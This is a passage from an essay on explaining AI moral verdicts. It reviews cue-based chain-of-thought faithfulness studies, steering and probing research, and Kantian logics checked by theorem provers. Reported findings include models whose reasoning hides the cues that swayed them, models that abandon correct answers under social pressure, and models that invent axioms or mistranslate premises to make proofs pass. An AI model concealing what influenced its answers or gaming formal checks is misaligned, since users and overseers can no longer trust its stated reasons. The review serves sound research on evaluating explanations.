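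A study in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) had a more promising result. Participants saw a floor map and a robot's planned route, and had to judge whether the route was possible and whether it was the best one. They could ask for explanations, which gave them details of the map they didn't know. Most participants then judged the routes correctly, and most found the explanations easy to understand.

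Those explanations were much less complete than a proof. They gave people the facts they were missing and left the reasoning to them. A borrower might already agree that deceiving people is wrong but think a rich lender won't mind. That borrower may need only line 3 of the Kantian derivation, that no lender would believe such promises if everyone made them. To choose that line, a program has to find out what the borrower believes, which it can't learn from the proof.

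## Whether a learned model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its verdict

A language model can ask what the borrower believes and then skip the points that aren't in dispute. People tend to rate its advice highly. But it generates both the verdict and the explanation by predicting text, rather than taking them from a formula as HERA does, so even a good reason may have had no effect on the verdict.

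Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning seems more likely to be faithful than a reason the model gives afterwards, because the model computes its answer partly from the text it has just written. But the description of the case is still part of the input, and anything in it can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

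### Planting a cue

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced what is now the standard test of faithfulness in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a version with four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different, wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue suggests.
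4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

In an invented example, a tester collects 1,000 descriptions of promises that a model calls wrong and adds the sentence "a professor of ethics finds this acceptable" to each. The verdict changes to "acceptable" in 200 cases, and the reasoning mentions the professor in 80 of them, so the model scores 80/200, or 40%. In the other 120 cases, the reasoning might cite the lender's wealth or the borrower's need, which may sound sensible, but those facts were already in the description when the verdict was "wrong".

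The score leaves out the 800 cases in which the verdict stayed the same, so a model that is easily swayed but always mentions the professor scores higher than a steadier one that doesn't. The score also depends on how stable the verdicts are. Suppose 30 of the 200 verdicts would have changed on a second run without any professor. In those cases there was no influence for the reasoning to mention. If all 80 mentions fall among the other 170, the score for those 170 is 47%.

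Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as a supposed expert's answer influenced models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied six kinds of cue to two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training rewarded models for using the cues, the models used them more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

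Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were not reliably higher for larger models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new cues were more obvious, that the new test counted more things as acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed.

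The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. As a second measure, Young ran a keyword search and had three other models judge the cases where it found nothing.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
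| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified it as relying on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. A chain of thought might mention the opinion and then contain an argument for the same answer as if the opinion had made no difference. A keyword search would count this as faithful, although it misleads the reader about what influenced the answer.

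### What the borrower gets to see

The borrower may never see the chain of thought, only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue and searched the chain of thought and the answer for words related to that cue. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

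The keyword search could account for part of this gap, because keywords such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent" can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. For the cue about unauthorised access, however, the search used words like "stolen" and "leaked", and 62.7% of those cases still showed the same pattern.

Newer models also leave influences out of their stated reasons, especially influences that reach them indirectly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They used users' preferences as cues, on matters such as politics or whether ethics should be based on consequences or duties. Each preference appeared either in the user's message or in something the model retrieved with a tool, such as the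 user's emails. It was either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material.

Gema and colleagues asked whether the reasoning stated a decision to fit the answer to the preference, which is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the preference. They calculated the rate of hidden adoption as

F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that match the preference and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers match and 40% of those state the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

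All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool and when they had to infer it. Hidden adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for preferences that came from a tool. An instruction to name the source of everything relevant narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. Similarly, a bank's assistant that reads a manager's emails before judging the borrower's promise might adopt the manager's moral outlook and give the borrower a reason that doesn't mention it.

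These rates probably overstate the hidden influence. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the cue was presented. Every question came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took a side would have matched the preference about half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which a model took a firm position without a cue, but the model could still have leaned one way on the remaining questions.

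### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test confuses incompleteness with inaccuracy. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few paragraphs, so it will leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava ran the cue test on three small models, which failed it in at least 80% of cases, and then applied other tests to the failures. One replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it. Another makes the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the cue test passed one of the others. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a cue's effect on the answer can pass through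 reasoning that never mentions the cue.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model, Gemma-3-4B, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was a tag or visual mark.

The distinction is fair, and it shows that these chains of thought often contribute to the verdict. But it doesn't help the borrower much. The professor's opinion may lead the model to argue that the promise is acceptable, and that argument may then lead to the verdict. Although the argument contributed, someone who wants to contest the verdict also needs to know about the professor's opinion. The borrower also receives only one explanation, rather than sixteen.

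### What can change a moral verdict

Most cue tests use questions with known answers, but several studies from 2026 used moral questions. They varied factors that should not affect a moral verdict and measured how much the verdicts changed. If such a change alters a verdict, moral reasons alone can't fully explain the verdict.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three small open-weight models moral questions preceded by one of 30 short texts about things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the texts changed the probability of choosing a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. On 500 situations from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, unpleasant texts made Gemma-3-4B 48 percentage points more likely to call an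 act wrong.

Some of these effects come from adding any text at all. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose the moral option than no text did, but compared with neutral texts, the drop was at most 9 points for any model. For Gemma on the Norm Bank, however, the effect of unpleasant texts was even larger when compared with neutral texts than with no text.

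Shaw and colleagues also used 250 longer dilemmas from Reddit, for which the models gave short reasons. The added text moved verdict probabilities by up to 28 points, but it did not significantly change the moral values that the models cited in their reasons. The program that classified these values recognised only five broad kinds, so it could have missed subtler changes. Still, readers could not have learned from the values it detected that a foul smell had influenced the verdict.

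The way someone tells a story can also change a model's verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They took 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. Four models then gave about 129,000 verdicts. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as change when someone asks the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

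In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which often makes her anxious, and ends by asking whether he was at fault. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reason was that he was overstepping boundaries and being paternalistic. That criticism may be fair, but it applies equally to the first version, so it doesn't explain why the verdict changed.

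Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's default prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. When they reversed the order, 22.8% of verdicts changed. When they gave the models only the story, without asking for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing across such changes of format.

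Users also push back. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any argument for it. They compared two rates:

- the beneficial rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when the pressure points to the right one
- the harmful rate, which is the share of right answers that a model abandons when the pressure points to the wrong one

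The study collected 972,000 responses. The ratio of the beneficial rate to the harmful rate should be well above 1 if the model can distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Under strongly worded pressure, it averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. GPT-4o, for example, corrected 20.9% of its wrong factual answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, but for moral questions the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised both rates, and telling them to judge independently lowered both.

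The moral ratio is hard to interpret because, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, when guessing between two options would give 50%. If a model's answers have no relation to the benchmark's, we can't expect it to distinguish corrections that match the benchmark from those that don't. More worryingly, under misleading pressure the models changed 41% of the correct moral answers to which they had assigned a probability above 0.9, compared with 19% for factual questions. High stated confidence in "it's wrong" therefore doesn't show that the model would keep its verdict, or the reason attached to it.

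### Reasons that don't track the case

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 cases from the moral benchmark that Kim and Flanigan used. People and models gave new verdicts on every case, and for three of the five case types they also chose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. These models are newer than the ones Kim and Flanigan tested, but the difference from the earlier results is so large that the earlier test questions may have been partly at fault.

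Machidon and colleagues compared grounds by dividing the number that both parties chose by the number that at least one chose. Suppose a person objects to the false promise because it is dishonest and harmful, and a model objects because it is dishonest and breaks a promise. They share one ground out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap between a person and a model was 0.35.

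Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral priorities. The difference is smaller than their conclusion suggests, since two people's reasons overlapped by only 0.42. The three leading models' reasons overlapped with one another by 0.69, so a bank that consulted all three would probably get less varied reasons than if it asked three people.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) also found little variation in models' reasons. They collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models and sorted the reasons by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. About 86% of the models' reasons were at the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's. The models' share hardly differed between a dilemma about a runaway trolley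 and one about stolen food.

Some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons from Kohlberg's top stages for choices that seemed typical of lower ones. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and treat it as incoherence. The evidence for incoherence is weak, because Kohlberg's stages classify how people reason, not what they choose, and people at the same stage can choose opposite acts. The uniformity of the models' reasons is a bigger problem for explanation. If a model appeals to human dignity in almost every case, the borrower learns little from that appeal about what decided this one.

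Reasons can also shift within a single chain of thought. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and two open-weight models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model divided 100 points at each step among five moral theories, including Kant's, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of moves from one step to the next, and about one chain in six had the same leading theory throughout. A chain of thought about the loan might begin with the duty to keep promises and end by adding up harms, so a borrower disputing the verdict wouldn't know which to challenge.

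The percentages may overstate the shifts. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change could put another theory ahead, and the instructions for the third step asked for multiple perspectives. Mixing theories may also improve the verdict. In a separate experiment, models answered 60.8% of questions correctly when they could mix theories and 53.4% when they had to keep to one.

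### Reading and changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula for detecting a concept, such as fairness, from these numbers. In steering, researchers change the numbers while the model is running to see whether the output changes.

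Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used both methods on 14 models. They looked for the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios and calculated

v = (average activations for that concern) − (average activations for the other scenarios)

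and then scaled v to length 1. If a new text produces activations h, the product v·h measures how strongly the text points in that direction. To steer the model, they replaced h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push and whether it is towards the concern or away from it.

The directions helped to pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the matching concern. They did so for all five concerns in all seven models trained only to predict text, so the directions do not depend on later training in how to respond to users. The separation was sometimes modest. The reported minimum was a labelled post outscoring a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

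Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. For instance, steering a model towards care made it give higher ratings to statements about care.

Yu and colleagues show that these concepts are present in the models and that changing them can change moral answers. But this doesn't establish that fairness decided the verdict on the loan. A probe may find fairness in the activations because the description is about a broken agreement, even if the model doesn't use it to compute the verdict. Steering changes the activations in a way that the loan description might never have done.

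A more direct test would remove the fairness direction v from the activations h for this case, by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, and run the model again. If the verdict changed, and removing unrelated directions did not change it, that would be good evidence that fairness affected the verdict. The researcher would still need to show that v represents fairness and not something that often accompanies it, such as talk of money.

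Huang and colleagues found that the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the best one for changing it. Their probes read the mix of moral theories best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, but steering seemed to reduce shifts between theories most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. The steering estimate is rough because it comes from stored activations, not newly generated text. When they steered the models during text generation, the link between keeping to one theory and answering correctly became slightly stronger in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. Mixed results from models with 70 billion parameters aren't surprising, given how hard it was to interpret even the small Moral Machine network.

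Steering may be more useful for getting models to disclose what influenced them. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) steered three small models towards acknowledging cues. The models relied on the cues about as often as before, but left this out of their reasoning less often. In the earlier example, the professor would still sway the verdict, but the borrower would be more likely to find out.

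### How much explanation is enough

Defenders of language models can reply that a reason can be useful even if it isn't fully faithful. If a model tells the borrower that the lender is relying on an empty promise, the borrower can judge that reason on its merits. People often come up with reasons after they have made a judgement, and we still find it useful to discuss them.

This reply seems right for advice, because the borrower can reject the reason and isn't bound by the verdict. The reasons should still be true and relevant, and the borrower should have some idea of how stable the verdict is. A quick way to check is to retell the story from the lender's side. If the verdict changes, the model's reasons may still be a useful list of considerations, but the borrower shouldn't rely much on the verdict.

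When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, it isn't enough for each stated reason to be sound on its merits, even if an employee reviews the refusals. The bank could give every rejected applicant a true and relevant reason, such as high debts, while approving other people with the same debts. Those reasons wouldn't explain why it refused some applicants and approved the others.

However, the bank can test a stated reason without looking inside the model. If debt was the reason, lowering the debt in the file should change the outcome, and changing the applicant's name or the phrase "I promise" should not. The bank would need to run each version several times, because verdicts vary from run to run. The results would also give someone like CK roughly the information that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough.

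Before using the model, the bank should run cue tests on cases like its own, including cues that arrive through emails and other retrieved documents. No study provides a pass mark, but the average disclosure rate in *Lie to Me*, 69.7%, would be too low. At that rate, about 300 of every 1,000 applicants whose outcome was changed by an irrelevant cue would receive an explanation that didn't mention it. It would be better still if the cue had no effect, since an applicant who learns that it decided the case has still lost the loan. Cue tests can also only find influences that somebody thought to look for.

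For binding verdicts, which take effect without anyone else deciding, the stated reasons should be enough to determine the outcome. None of these studies shows a language model that meets this standard, and a high score on cue tests wouldn't prove that one does. Designers could meet the standard by dividing the work, much as Kwon and colleagues did. The model would list the relevant facts, and a written rule, a theorem prover or a person who sees only the list would decide. The listed facts would then be the reasons for the verdict, but a foul smell or a manager's email could still influence which facts the model lists.

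## How a real situation gets into the logic

The person who lists the facts of a case settles part of the verdict before the theorem prover runs. Singh's program needs someone to divide the case into circumstances, an act and a goal. *Automated Kantian Ethics* presents the program as the middle of a larger "ethics engine", in which an "input parser" would turn a real dilemma into a maxim and an output parser would turn the verdict into an instruction. Singh built only the middle part and calls translating a dilemma into a maxim an open problem.

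### One act, several descriptions

Singh's example is a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, where shrapnel would probably hurt civilians. Each of these maxims is a true description of the attack:

- At war, bomb a weapons factory, to end the war soon.
- At war, bomb a factory beside a hospital, to end the war soon.
- At war, do something that will probably injure patients, to end the war soon.

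Singh wants the parser to return roughly the second. The first would leave the hospital out of the prover's input, and a relative of an injured patient could read the whole proof without finding a false line. Even including the hospital may not help much, because Singh tests whether the goal would fail if everyone acted on the maxim. The injuries therefore count only if they affect how soon such attacks end wars.

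Some critics of Kant object that his test would forbid a man to marry a man, because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians often reply that this objection uses the wrong maxim, because the relevant circumstance is that he loves this man, not that he is a man, and everyone could marry the person they love. Singh points out that choosing the maxim about love requires knowing a social fact, that people generally marry for love and not just because of a partner's gender. A parser that had learned from a society with other views of marriage might choose the maxim about gender, and the prover could not detect this.

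People can also choose a description to get the verdict they want, a problem known as the tailoring objection. Suppose John Doe's maxim is to lie for easy money when one's name is John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only people called John Doe would lie, so lenders would go on trusting borrowers and the lie would still work. The maxim passes the test, though it plainly shouldn't. One reply is that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but the program would need a definition of moral relevance, and Singh accepts that it lacks one.

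Singh suggests two remedies: rules of thumb for "moral closeness" and machine learning that finds the right maxim. With the second, a learned model would choose the maxim, and that choice can decide the verdict.

### A logic without circumstances

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, deals with tailoring by leaving circumstances out. In Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, a maxim consists only of an act and a purpose. The main operators are:

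- Does(a, b): agent a performs action b.
- Causes(Does(a, b), φ): a's doing b brings φ about.
- Wills(a, φ): a is committed to making φ true. Nobody wills both φ and its opposite, and anyone who wills φ also wills whatever follows from φ.
- For(Does(a, b), φ): a does b in order to bring φ about. This is a maxim, and it implies that a does b, that a wills φ, and that b causes φ.
- Perm, Imp and Obl: a maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory.

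In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making Jan a false promise to repay it:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The universalising step replaces names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything else that the purpose names, becomes "every". Anyone whom only the act names becomes "some". The result is

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

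which means that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both this law and the maxim itself.

Olson's proof that Karli's maxim is impermissible uses three premises about the world:

- B1: Someone other than Karli wants money to travel.
- B2: A promise gets someone money to travel only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
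- B3: People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills a world where the universal law holds. By B1, someone else there wants money to travel, so someone makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises.
3. By B2, promises don't get anyone money to travel, so Karli's false promise won't either.
4. Karli also wills to act on her maxim, so she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
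5. She therefore wills two opposite things, which is a contradiction, and the maxim is impermissible.

This proof cites its premise about trust, unlike Singh's published proof about lying. But Olson wrote it by hand, so it lacks Isabelle's guarantee. Permissions are also harder to explain than prohibitions in this logic. People can inspect the contradiction behind a prohibition, but a permission depends on there being no contradiction, which no program can always confirm.

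Olson also proves that it is wrong to murder a rival for a job and wrong never to help anyone. In the second proof, Karli's maxim is never to help others, in order to have leisure time. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But everyone needs help to stay alive, so Karli wills a world in which she is dead, which contradicts a rule that only living agents can will anything. From this, Olson derives a duty to help someone. The definition of obligation reverses the act but keeps the purpose, so the formula literally obliges Karli to help someone *in order to have leisure time*.

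### What one false promise does

B3 is false of any world like ours, where lenders go on lending although some borrowers lie. Suppose we add one fact to Olson's premises, that Bob once made a false promise to Ann. Karli now wants to make Jan an honest promise, to get money to travel:

1. Bob made a false promise, so by B3 nobody believes any promise.
2. By B2, no promise gets anyone money to travel.
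3. Anyone who wills something also wills what the facts imply, so Karli wills that her promise won't get her the money.
4. In acting on her maxim, she wills that it will.
5. This is a contradiction, so the honest promise is impermissible.

Karli's honest promise passes Olson's test if we leave out Bob's lie, because nothing in a world of honest promises makes people stop believing them. If we include the lie, her honest promise and her false one are both wrong for the same reason, that promises don't work. If we also add that someone once got travel money by making a promise, the premises contradict each other, and the test no longer applies because it requires a consistent description of the world.

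B3 is a problem even without Bob. To act on her original maxim, Karli has to make a false promise, and by B3 that one promise is enough to destroy all trust. The contradiction then follows without B1 or the universal law, so the proof doesn't need the question "what if everyone did that?", which is central to Kant's test.

Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches, which "all" and "some" can't express, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". If people believed promises as long as most were honest, Bob's lie would do no harm and Karli's honest promise would pass. B1 would then also have to be stronger, because one other person who wants to travel can't make most promises false.

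### Keeping circumstances or dropping them

Olson's choice does rule out the John Doe maxim, because his form of maxim has no place for the condition "when my name is John Doe", and universalising replaces the agent's name with "everyone". The resulting law is that everyone who wants money lies to someone.

The marriage example also gives a good result. If Adam marries Ben to spend his life with him, his purpose involves both men, so "every" replaces both names. The universal law is then that everyone who wants to spend their life with someone marries that person. This is close to the maxim Kantians recommend, and nobody had to decide whether gender was relevant to reach it.

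The drawback is that some circumstances do matter. In the murderer example, Singh can write "when a murderer is at the door" into the maxim. In Olson's logic, a lie told to Bill to keep Sara safe becomes a law that everyone who wants someone to be safe lies to somebody. With a premise like B3, but about lies, that maxim would be impermissible. A user could get round this by defining a special act, "lie to a murderer", because the universalising step changes only names, not the definitions of acts. But John Doe could then define "make a false promise as John Doe", and the tailoring objection would return.

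Olson acknowledges that the logic starts from a description of the act that has already been chosen. If Karli murders Jan, "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is also true, and a maxim that describes the act that way might be permissible. The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. Olson therefore claims only that the logic reduces how much moral intuition people have to write into a machine, since some may still be needed.

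Olson also leaves a full account of causation for later work. The rules make every purposeful act succeed, because acting for a purpose implies that the act causes that purpose to be achieved. Olson explains that a rational agent must believe the act is effective, which is more plausible but weaker than the formal rule.

### Principles from people, facts from data

B3 is a claim about how people behave, so a designer could try to learn it from data. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a similar division of labour between logic and data. They write an act as an action plan, which states that an agent will do something when certain reasons apply. An ethical principle, written in logic, then yields a test proposition that must be true if the plan is ethical. Observation and machine learning help determine whether the proposition is true.

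In one example, someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. Under a principle much like Kant's, the thief must be able to rationally believe it is possible that everyone steals when these reasons apply, that the reasons still apply to the thief, and that the thief steals, all at the same time. The thief can't believe this, because if everyone stole for these reasons, shops would install security measures and nobody would get away with it. Researchers could check whether shops would do this by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

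In another example, the plan is for an ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever they would save time, even when there is no emergency. If the data give reason to think that drivers would ignore sirens after such misuse, the plan is unethical.

For the borrower, the factual question would be close to line 3 of the Kantian derivation, whether lenders would still believe such promises if everyone made them. A learned model could predict this, and the bank could check the model's other predictions against what lenders actually do. London's argument for judging a system by its accuracy fits these factual predictions better than it fits moral verdicts. But nobody has data from a world in which everyone makes false promises, so the model has to extrapolate a long way.

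Someone also has to write the action plan. Kim and colleagues require its reasons to be the most general conditions that the agent thinks justify the act. The thief's plan therefore mentions an item in a shop, not a watch, because the justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. If John Doe would be just as willing to lie under another name, his name doesn't belong in the plan either.

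This seems a better answer to tailoring than dropping every circumstance, but it depends on an honest account of the agent's reasons. Kim and colleagues treat the designer of a self-driving vehicle's software as the agent. They note that a real thief would probably have further reasons, such as believing that the shop can easily bear the loss. With each extra reason, others would act on the plan in fewer cases, which is how John Doe's maxim passed Singh's test.

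### Checking what another system proposes

LogiKEy instead uses an ethical reasoner to vet the actions a planner proposes. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the reasoner receives these actions, pointers to relevant data, and a written ethical or legal theory. It returns a judgement on each action and an explanation. They regard the reasoner as an extra layer of control over a planner that should ideally have some ethical competence already.

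The assessment can be no better than the description of the action. If the drone's planner proposes "destroy the factory" and the reasoner has no data about the hospital, it may approve the attack and give the accurate explanation that it found no rule against destroying factories.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a small program with the same limitation. It gives each ethical property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. To compare two actions, it finds the highest priority at which they differ and selects the one with fewer violations there. In one scenario, an attacker asks where a person is. A truthful answer endangers life and a false one violates truthfulness, so the program selects the lie and reports that priority 100 was decisive.

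The program represents the danger as a single true-or-false value. If the input describing the scenario sets that value to false, the two answers differ only in truthfulness, and the program would choose to tell the attacker the truth. Drechsler and Plump accept that their guarantee depends on such input. In their example, an assistant puts emotional pressure on a user. If an earlier component classifies the pressure as non-manipulative, the program can reach a decision that is formally correct but inappropriate.

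### Language models as translators

Language models can now do some of the work of Singh's missing parser. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined it with Isabelle and LogiKEy's library of logics. Each of their cases has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion, all in English. The explanation is valid if it and the premises together imply the conclusion. The system has four stages:

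1. A language model translates the case into a chosen logic and sketches a proof.
2. An automated check confirms that Isabelle can read the formulas and that the premises and explanation don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation. The cycle can repeat up to three times.

The consistency check in the second stage is the kind that Singh's proof about jokes needed.

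Farjami and colleagues assembled 103 cases. Bioethics accounts for 47 of them, including 13 about euthanasia. The other 56 test more general skills: 24 concern concepts such as necessity and permission, 17 default assumptions, 10 common sense and 5 classical logic. The team tried four logics with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both of which newer models have since overtaken. With GPT-4o, the system reached a valid explanation in these shares of cases:

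| Logic | All 103 cases | 47 bioethics cases | 10 common-sense cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no operator for obligation | 39.8% | 12.8% | 80.0% |
| KD, the standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 76.6% | 50.0% |
| Åqvist's system E | 51.5% | 38.3% | 60.0% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% |

The best overall rate, 77.67%, came from the logic in which Chisholm's four ordinary sentences contradict each other. It beat Carmo and Jones's logic by only three cases and did worse on bioethics, so the ranking may depend heavily on the mix of cases. First-order logic did best on common sense, and Farjami and colleagues conclude that designers should choose a logic to suit the subject.

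These percentages measure how often Isabelle accepted a proof, sometimes of a revised explanation. They don't show that the explanation was good or that the formulas matched the English. Farjami and colleagues take no position on how the cases should be decided, and they did not test whether people would find the revisions natural.

### The patient with a fever

In one case, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Two moral premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment, and the explanation has four steps:

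1. Respect for autonomy would normally make the refusal a reason not to treat.
2. The benefit to the patient is a reason to treat.
3. The patient was not mentally competent, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision.
4. The reason not to treat therefore no longer counts, and the reason to treat remains.

Many readers would accept this as it stands, but Isabelle couldn't complete the proof because no premise states that you ought to do what the remaining reason favours. The four logics also lack an operator for "is a reason for". In first-order logic, GPT-4o represented this relation as a predicate. In KD, it used a single symbol for the statement that the benefit is a reason to treat, which hides the connection between the benefit and the treatment. In system E, it first used a conditional obligation, then replaced that with a single symbol during revision. None of these three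 attempts produced a valid explanation.

With the logic of Carmo and Jones, GPT-4o represented both reasons as conditional obligations. It then added a premise that the duty to give life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. In simplified symbols, this is

O(treat | the refusal is not autonomous)

The refusal is not autonomous, so you ought to treat, and this time the system reached a valid explanation.

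It is hard to tell whether the model found the missing reason or only added a premise that would complete the proof. The original explanation left out a step, and the new premise is plausible. A doctor who disagrees with the verdict can now dispute that premise directly, which a one-line verdict from Delphi would not allow.

However, the new premise and step 3 seem to be enough for the conclusion alone, so weighing the reasons is no longer necessary. The premise also covers more than the explanation did. If the patient had signed a statement while healthy refusing this treatment, the feverish refusal would still not be autonomous, so the premise would still require treatment. Someone reasoning from the original explanation could count the signed statement as a new reason not to treat.

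The four stages can't distinguish a reason the explanation left out from one added only to make the proof work. The loop stops once Isabelle accepts a proof of the conclusion it started with, and the consistency check rejects only premises that lead to a contradiction. A useful test would be to start from the opposite conclusion, that you ought not to treat the patient, and give a matching explanation. If the model then added that even a confused refusal takes precedence over wellbeing, and Isabelle accepted that proof too, the first proof would be little evidence that treating the patient is right.

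### Judging a translation without an answer key

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines whether language models translate a problem into whatever formulas make the proof easy, even if those formulas misrepresent the English. Models rarely did this when they translated and proved in a single pass. When the stages were separate, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, and comparing the two stages can reveal this. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated the premises, which a language model acting as judge could not detect. The mistranslations are more worrying for the borrower, because a wrong premise would look like a translation of the borrower's own account.

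The obvious way to check a translation is to compare it with an expert's. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) mentions methods that test whether each formula implies the other, but these need the expert's version first. Writing correct formulas takes so much expertise that, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), most researchers instead test whether a translation leads to the right inference. This is a weak test in ethics, since a bad translation can easily lead to the verdict everyone expects.

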